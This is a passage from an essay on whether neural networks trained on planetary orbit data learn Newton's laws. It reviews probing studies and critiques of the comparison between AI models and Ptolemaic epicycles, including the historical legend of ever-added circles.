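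This method worked because Liu and colleagues had simplified the problem by making all their planets orbit the same star, so the current position alone determines the acceleration. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies tenfold, and two positions give no information about it. The network would need at least a third position to measure how sharply the path bends. Many of their sequences also have six months between positions. Mercury goes round the Sun twice in that time, so two successive positions do not show which way a planet like it is moving. Cutting the context to two positions would therefore not have fixed the original experiment.

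The network with the long context predicted better because it could use a hundred positions, so an error in any one of them mattered less. Its ellipses also describe the simulated orbits correctly, unlike Ptolemy's circles. Liu and colleagues call this curve-fitting. They speculate, plausibly, that a force-based network would work better in situations unlike its training data, but it did worse on the predictions they tested.

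### Supplying some of the physics

A few years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network. They used 30 years of positions from NASA's tables for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. These data were more realistic than the later simulations in that the bodies pull on one another. But NASA calculates the tables using gravitational theory fitted to observations, so they are much cleaner than raw observations.

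Lemos and colleagues designed the network around Newton's laws of motion:

- The network calculates a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies, using their separation and one adjustable number for each body.
- The force on one body of a pair is equal and opposite to the force on the other.
- The forces on a body add up, and its acceleration is the total divided by its adjustable number, which therefore acts as its mass.

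Training adjusted the masses and the part of the network that calculates the force. Lemos and colleagues then ran a symbolic regression on that part alone. Of the more than a hundred million formulas the search tried, the best had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted away from the true orbits after several months. The network's estimates of the masses were wrong by 9.1 per cent on average. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula into the network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The masses that were least accurate after this second fit belonged to bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. These are hard to estimate because a body's mass cancels out of its own motion and shows only in its pull on other bodies.

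The result depended on the assumptions they supplied, and they say the law could not have been recovered without such assumptions. Besides the laws of motion, they gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale, on which an inverse-square law is a straight line, and rotated the data at random so that no direction was special. The network had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance. This was a much narrower task than that of the transformer of Vafa and colleagues, which began without any notion of force or mass.

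In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 100,000 pairs of bodies. It was almost the same size as that of Vafa and colleagues and had the same number of bins. Some versions also had to output a physical quantity during training, such as the planet's angular momentum. A planet's angular momentum is proportional to the area that the line from the planet to its star sweeps out in a given time, so constant angular momentum amounts to Kepler's area law.

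Training the network to output angular momentum as well improved its predicted orbits, even though it did not use that output when predicting. Christou and colleagues tested this on only 16 new systems, predicting 128 steps for each. They also found that a network could get better at estimating a physical quantity without getting better at long predictions, so the extra training helps only if the network uses what it has learned to compute the next position.

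### What a probe can show

A linear probe can show that a quantity is present in a network, but not that the network has the right rule for what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright and balance it. A controller planned the cart's moves using a copy of the simulator. When they added random errors to the copy's rule of motion, a probe could still read the positions and speeds perfectly, but the controller performed worse. Liu and colleagues avoided this particular problem by also measuring their networks' predictions.

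A probe can also find a regularity that was already plain in the data. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network trained on simulated orbits, without physical quantities as labels. Some of its internal signals repeat at the frequency of the orbit, and plotting frequency against orbit size on logarithmic scales gives a line with slope −1.4991, close to the −1.5 required by Kepler's third law. The network preserved the frequencies accurately, but any signal that faithfully tracks an orbit repeats when the orbit does, so the law was bound to appear once someone plotted the two quantities that Kepler had related.

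To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the quantity's internal value and checking whether the prediction changes to match. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a study of transformers trained on oscillating systems that set out four criteria for such claims, two based on correlation and two on causal tests. The R² values for force and ellipses are correlational evidence.

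The inductive bias probe avoids some of these problems because it tests how a network handles new tasks. Its limitation, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the researcher has to choose which state to test for. For orbits they chose positions, velocities and masses, and built the invented quantities as weighted sums of these. An ellipse, the planet's place on it and the star's mass contain the same information, but converting them into positions and velocities takes a complicated calculation. A network that stored orbits as ellipses could therefore do badly on this probe even though it had all the necessary information. The results for long contexts suggest this could be true of the original transformer, though Liu and colleagues did not look for ellipses in that network.

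In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) treat the work of Vafa and colleagues as the starkest example of a gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that studying a trained network teaches us about the network, not about the world, and that researchers should therefore build the search for mechanisms into training. The successes of Lemos and colleagues and of Christou and colleagues support this advice. But the claim that such networks consistently fail to learn Newton's mechanics is too broad, because Liu and colleagues have now found the gravitational force in one of these networks, though only for a single star.

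Posner and colleagues also recall a standard example from the philosophy of explanation. Given the Sun's height in the sky, we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow's length, or the shadow's length from the flagpole's height, but only the flagpole explains the shadow. Similarly, Newton could derive the inverse-square force from Kepler's ellipses and the ellipses from the force. Finding either one inside a network therefore does not settle whether the network has an explanation or only an equivalent description.

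Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. On this account, a network understands something to the extent that it contains a model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. He thinks that deep networks often meet this condition, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of pieces that work locally, with few general principles connecting them. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues fits this description fairly well. It predicts orbits in systems it was not trained on, which it could not do by memorising, but it cannot predict the force on the same planets with similar success.

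Even the force test only required the network to predict new quantities for the kind of orbit it had trained on, and Newton's theory applies far more widely.

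## The comparison of AI models with epicycles

People who compare AI models with epicycles usually mean that the models are too complicated, that they predict without explaining, or both. The complaint about complexity relies most on the legend that astronomers kept adding circles to Ptolemy's system.

### Eighty circles and a hundred million weights

Still Water's *AI Planetary World Model Error (Harvard/MIT)*, a blog post about the orbit experiments, compares the complexity of neural networks to that of old planetary models, "some with as many as 80 epicycles". That number is part of the legend. The post credits its account of Copernicus to "Gingrich", presumably Owen Gingerich, the historian who did much to discredit the legend.

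Ptolemy's model for the longitude of Mars has five parameters, while the orbit network has 109 million weights. Large networks come closer than Ptolemy's model to being able to fit any data, an ability that critics wrongly attribute to his model. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters on examples with random labels. The networks learned every label, although there was no pattern to find.

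### Many parameters and good predictions

Networks of the same design as those that fitted random labels predicted new examples well when the labels were real, even though a model that flexible ought to predict badly, like the three-day cycle fitted to the bus times. As a network grows, its error on new data often falls, rises until the network is just big enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. According to textbook statistics, the error should keep rising once the model starts copying chance errors. A common hypothesis is that training steers a large network towards simpler solutions. Freeborn adds that attackers have extracted word-for-word passages of training text from language models, but that such passages are very rare compared with everything else the models produce.

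*Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) uses a much simpler method to show how a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. Mitra scatters 50 points at random around a straight line. To predict the value at a new place, he averages the 20 nearest points, giving the closer ones more weight. A point's weight grows without limit as the distance to it shrinks to zero, so the curve passes through every point. The curve reaches the points in narrow spikes and elsewhere stays close to the true line, because there it averages many points. As the amount of data grows, the method's error approaches the smallest possible.

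Beyond the last data point, this method's curve goes flat instead of following the line. The amount of data it needs also grows steeply with the number of input variables. Mitra estimates that 90 per cent accuracy with ten variables takes about a million examples. He thinks such fitting gives no theoretical insight.

Simple overfitting is therefore the wrong charge against large networks, as it was against Ptolemy.

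### Patterns and rules

A model can predict well and still have the wrong rule. Rohit Krishnan makes this complaint about language models, the programs behind chatbots, in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon. He argues that many different rules can produce the same pattern and that training doesn't reliably find the right one. He tested small transformers on sums of a few waves and on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. From these tests and the orbit experiments, he concludes that AI is stuck at the stage of Ptolemaic astronomy, "scholastically adding epicycles upon epicycles".

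Astronomers weren't adding epicycles, but the history still supports his argument. A different kind of observation, the phases of Venus, showed that Ptolemy's arrangement was wrong, which more measurements of longitude could not have done. Krishnan says something similar about AI, that models sometimes find the right rule if their data cover enough different aspects of the world.

Krishnan also gives reasons to doubt the comparison. Planetary motion had one compact law for Newton to find, whereas he thinks the laws behind human writing are "legion". If so, a good model of language may have to be large, and its size doesn't show that it is wrong. He adds in a footnote that the orbit experiments show only what one kind of training produced, which doesn't establish the limits of what a network could represent.

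Krishnan expects the worst failures of AI to resemble market crashes, in which large, opaque algorithms do things that nobody wanted. He would control AI much as governments control an economy, with many rules, strict supervision and regular data collection. His advice follows from doubt about what the models have learned and does not depend on the legend.

### Models of the brain

Neuroscientists now train transformers on recordings of nerve cells. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, such a model might forecast the cells' activity very well without helping anyone understand what the circuit computes. The essay contrasts this with the equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, which describe a nerve impulse with four variables and explain it by sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. On this view, a theory is a compressed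 description, short enough for a person to work through mentally.

The essay wrongly claims that astronomers kept adding epicycles for a thousand years, and that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy's system. The second claim is roughly true of Copernicus's system, but Kepler had greatly improved the predictions by Newton's time.

The argument about compression needs neither claim, since Newton's law also covers falling stones and the tides. But Ptolemy's model also compressed the data considerably. Freeborn uses a test from information theory, in which a model captures a real pattern only if the model and its corrections together take less space to write down than the raw data. Suppose someone records the longitude of Mars to the nearest arcminute every day for a century. Each of the 36,525 positions is one of 21,600 possibilities and takes about 14.4 bits. If Ptolemy's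 model, with well-chosen parameters, is never wrong by more than 30 arcminutes, each correction is one of 61 possibilities and takes about 5.9 bits. The parameters add almost nothing, so the record shrinks by more than half. With Kepler's ellipse and errors of up to 6 arcminutes, each correction takes about 3.7 bits.

Freeborn uses astronomers to illustrate degrees of understanding. He says that Tycho could list the positions of Mars and interpolate between them, Kepler derived them from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a force. Gauss then explained the inverse-square law by a field that spreads out evenly in three dimensions. This scale understates Tycho's work, since he had a theory of Mars as well as a list. It also omits Ptolemy, whose model ranks well above a list of positions by the compression test.

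As Freeborn says, compression is not enough, because a network may compress its training data by using an accidental clue. An image classifier, for instance, may rely on the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it.

### Accurate predictions from wrong theories

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will produce "the equivalents of epicycles across fields". They argue that if AI improves the predictions of a wrong theory, researchers may keep using the theory longer. They had already made the comparison in a *Nature* comment, *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* (2025).

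Copernicus used about as many circles as Ptolemy, and the Earth-centred theory lasted even though its predictions did not keep improving. Some comparisons of AI models with epicycles instead repeat the legend that astronomers added an epicycle for every discrepancy until a far simpler Sun-centred model replaced theirs.

Kepler's substitute hypothesis is a closer test of their worry. The model was wrong but predicted Mars's longitudes very accurately, and Kepler still rejected it because it gave the wrong distances. An accurate model is likely to prolong a wrong theory only if nobody tests the theory on anything else.

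Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study by Hao and colleagues, which examined papers from six fields and found that those using AI were more likely to solve known problems within existing frameworks than to raise new ones. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* calls this danger "hypernormal science". In its example, a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might predict them all perfectly and never lead anyone to radio. Maxwell's equations led to radio because they implied waves that nobody had yet detected.

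### A benchmark for every ability

David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the legend to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score AI models. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks, a single statistical factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. When he grouped models by release date, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 77 per cent in mid-2024. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models were becoming more specialised, though each of these groups had only seven models.

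Whenever models gain a new ability, such as using software tools, researchers introduce a new benchmark to measure it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares each new benchmark to an added epicycle. Kepler's step would correspond to finding a few underlying dimensions that account for all the scores, and Newton's to finding a law for how those dimensions change.

Comparing new benchmarks to epicycles confuses measurements with parts of a model. A new benchmark is more like a new kind of observation, such as the width of the half Moon, which exposed errors that longitudes had hidden. Krakauer fairly objects that there is no theory of how benchmark scores should be related, but using fewer benchmarks wouldn't provide one.

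### From laws back to predictions

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that AI is going through the history of physics backwards. People started with forecasts based on repeating cycles, moved on to formulas such as Kepler's laws, and then found principles from which the formulas follow. Early AI programs such as BACON searched data for formulas. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, are among the best-known recent systems. Both are very accurate, but neither gives an explicit law.

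Shalyt and colleagues compare AI models mainly with Maya astronomy, the Antikythera mechanism and other ancient forecasting methods. They note that Ptolemy had principles, although these were partly metaphysical. Calendar cycles are a better parallel than epicycles for a system that gives answers without a picture of what produces them. The Antikythera mechanism fits less well because its pin and slot reproduce the motion of an epicycle.

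The trend also depends on which systems one counts. Shalyt and colleagues say it reflects researchers' incentives and is not a universal law, and some of their examples are exceptions to it. Language models have recently produced formulas in particle physics and proofs of open mathematical questions. A proof offers more than a bare prediction because other people or a computer can check every step.

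They also borrow an argument from the philosopher Mario Bunge, who held that a theory that only links inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles" that anyone could question or prove wrong. They add that such a system cannot go through the kind of crisis Kuhn described, because its developers can only re-optimise it. Ptolemaic astronomy is a poor example of such a crisis, and its tables badly needed re-optimising. But Bunge's point about handles is a good one, because distances were the handle that let Kepler reject his substitute hypothesis.

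### Fitting data and interpreting it

In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, makes the general objection without mentioning epicycles. He distinguishes fitting data from interpreting it. Researchers who fit data expect it to contain everything they need, while those who interpret data combine it with human-made models to learn about the processes that generated it.

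Pearl first objects that relying on fitting alone is slow. Evolution produced human intelligence from raw experience, but most urgent problems must be solved quickly and with little data. When COVID-19 broke out, people had to act on sparse and unreliable reports, so they relied on existing models of how epidemics spread. Existing theory also helps researchers choose which data to collect. Kepler's idea of a force from the Sun, for example, was wrong in its details but helped him choose the right measurements.

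Pearl also argues that the form in which a system stores knowledge limits the questions it can answer, especially questions about what would happen if something changed. Ptolemy's model, for example, can't predict how Mars would move if the Sun vanished. Newton's laws predict that it would move off in a nearly straight line. The network that Lemos and colleagues built from forces between pairs of bodies could also make a prediction, since removing the Sun only means leaving out some of the forces. Pearl adds that people think in terms of cause and effect, so a system has to express its conclusions to them in those terms.

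He recommends combining the two approaches. In an exchange with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, he disagreed that causal reasoning is just one more inductive bias for a learning system. He compared discovering causes to finding a needle in a haystack, which is probably impossible for someone who has never seen a needle. The orbit experiments partly support him. Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation after supplying the laws of motion, but Liu and colleagues found a quantity close to the force in networks that had been given no information about forces.

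### When prediction is enough

Some people accept that AI models predict without explaining and think it doesn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor name the statistician Leo Breiman as a strong advocate of judging models by their predictions, a view he often based on his experience in industry. Many AI researchers cite the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that methods using massive computation and data often outperform those built on human theories. The World Economic Forum's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* (2018) asks whether we can go on denying that machines have better knowledge if their predictions become nearly flawless.

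The essay in The Transmitter grants part of this. The two main US agencies that fund science spend over $50 billion a year, about 250 times the federal arts budget. The essay infers that the public pays for useful results. If AI delivers treatments without understanding, most people will probably be content.

Reliable predictions can also justify belief, even if we don't know how the program that made them works. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them with high accuracy. He says it seems fair to believe that its next prediction will be at least nearly right.

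This is a good defence as long as people have tested the model on the quantity they want. Ptolemy's model of the Moon is an example of what can go wrong otherwise, since it gave good longitudes but badly wrong distances.

The need for understanding also varies by field. Narayanan and Kapoor say that understanding is the whole aim of pure mathematics, that the forecast may be all that matters in weather forecasting, and that most fields lie somewhere between.

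### Learning from the model

Researchers can have both a network's predictions and an explanation if they can work out what the network has learned. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. There, Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks that other tools, perhaps also AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

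Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach people concepts that a neural network has learned. She had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, without explaining the concepts in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the program's moves, though it is hard to judge how fully. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that some AI discoveries may rely on mathematics that nobody can explain to humans, in which case insisting on human understanding might slow progress.

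The history of epicycles gives some hope of interpreting AI models. In *Big Data Doesn't Interpret Itself* (MIT Physics, 2019), Frank Wilczek says that Ptolemy's work was essential to Copernicus, who found a physical explanation for "coincidences" among the parameters of Ptolemy's models. For example, three planets' epicycles were all synchronized with the Sun. Copernicus could see this because Ptolemy's parameters were the sizes, speeds and directions of circles, with only a few for each planet. Nobody knows in advance what a neural network's weights represent, so researchers must first find out which combinations of them mean anything.
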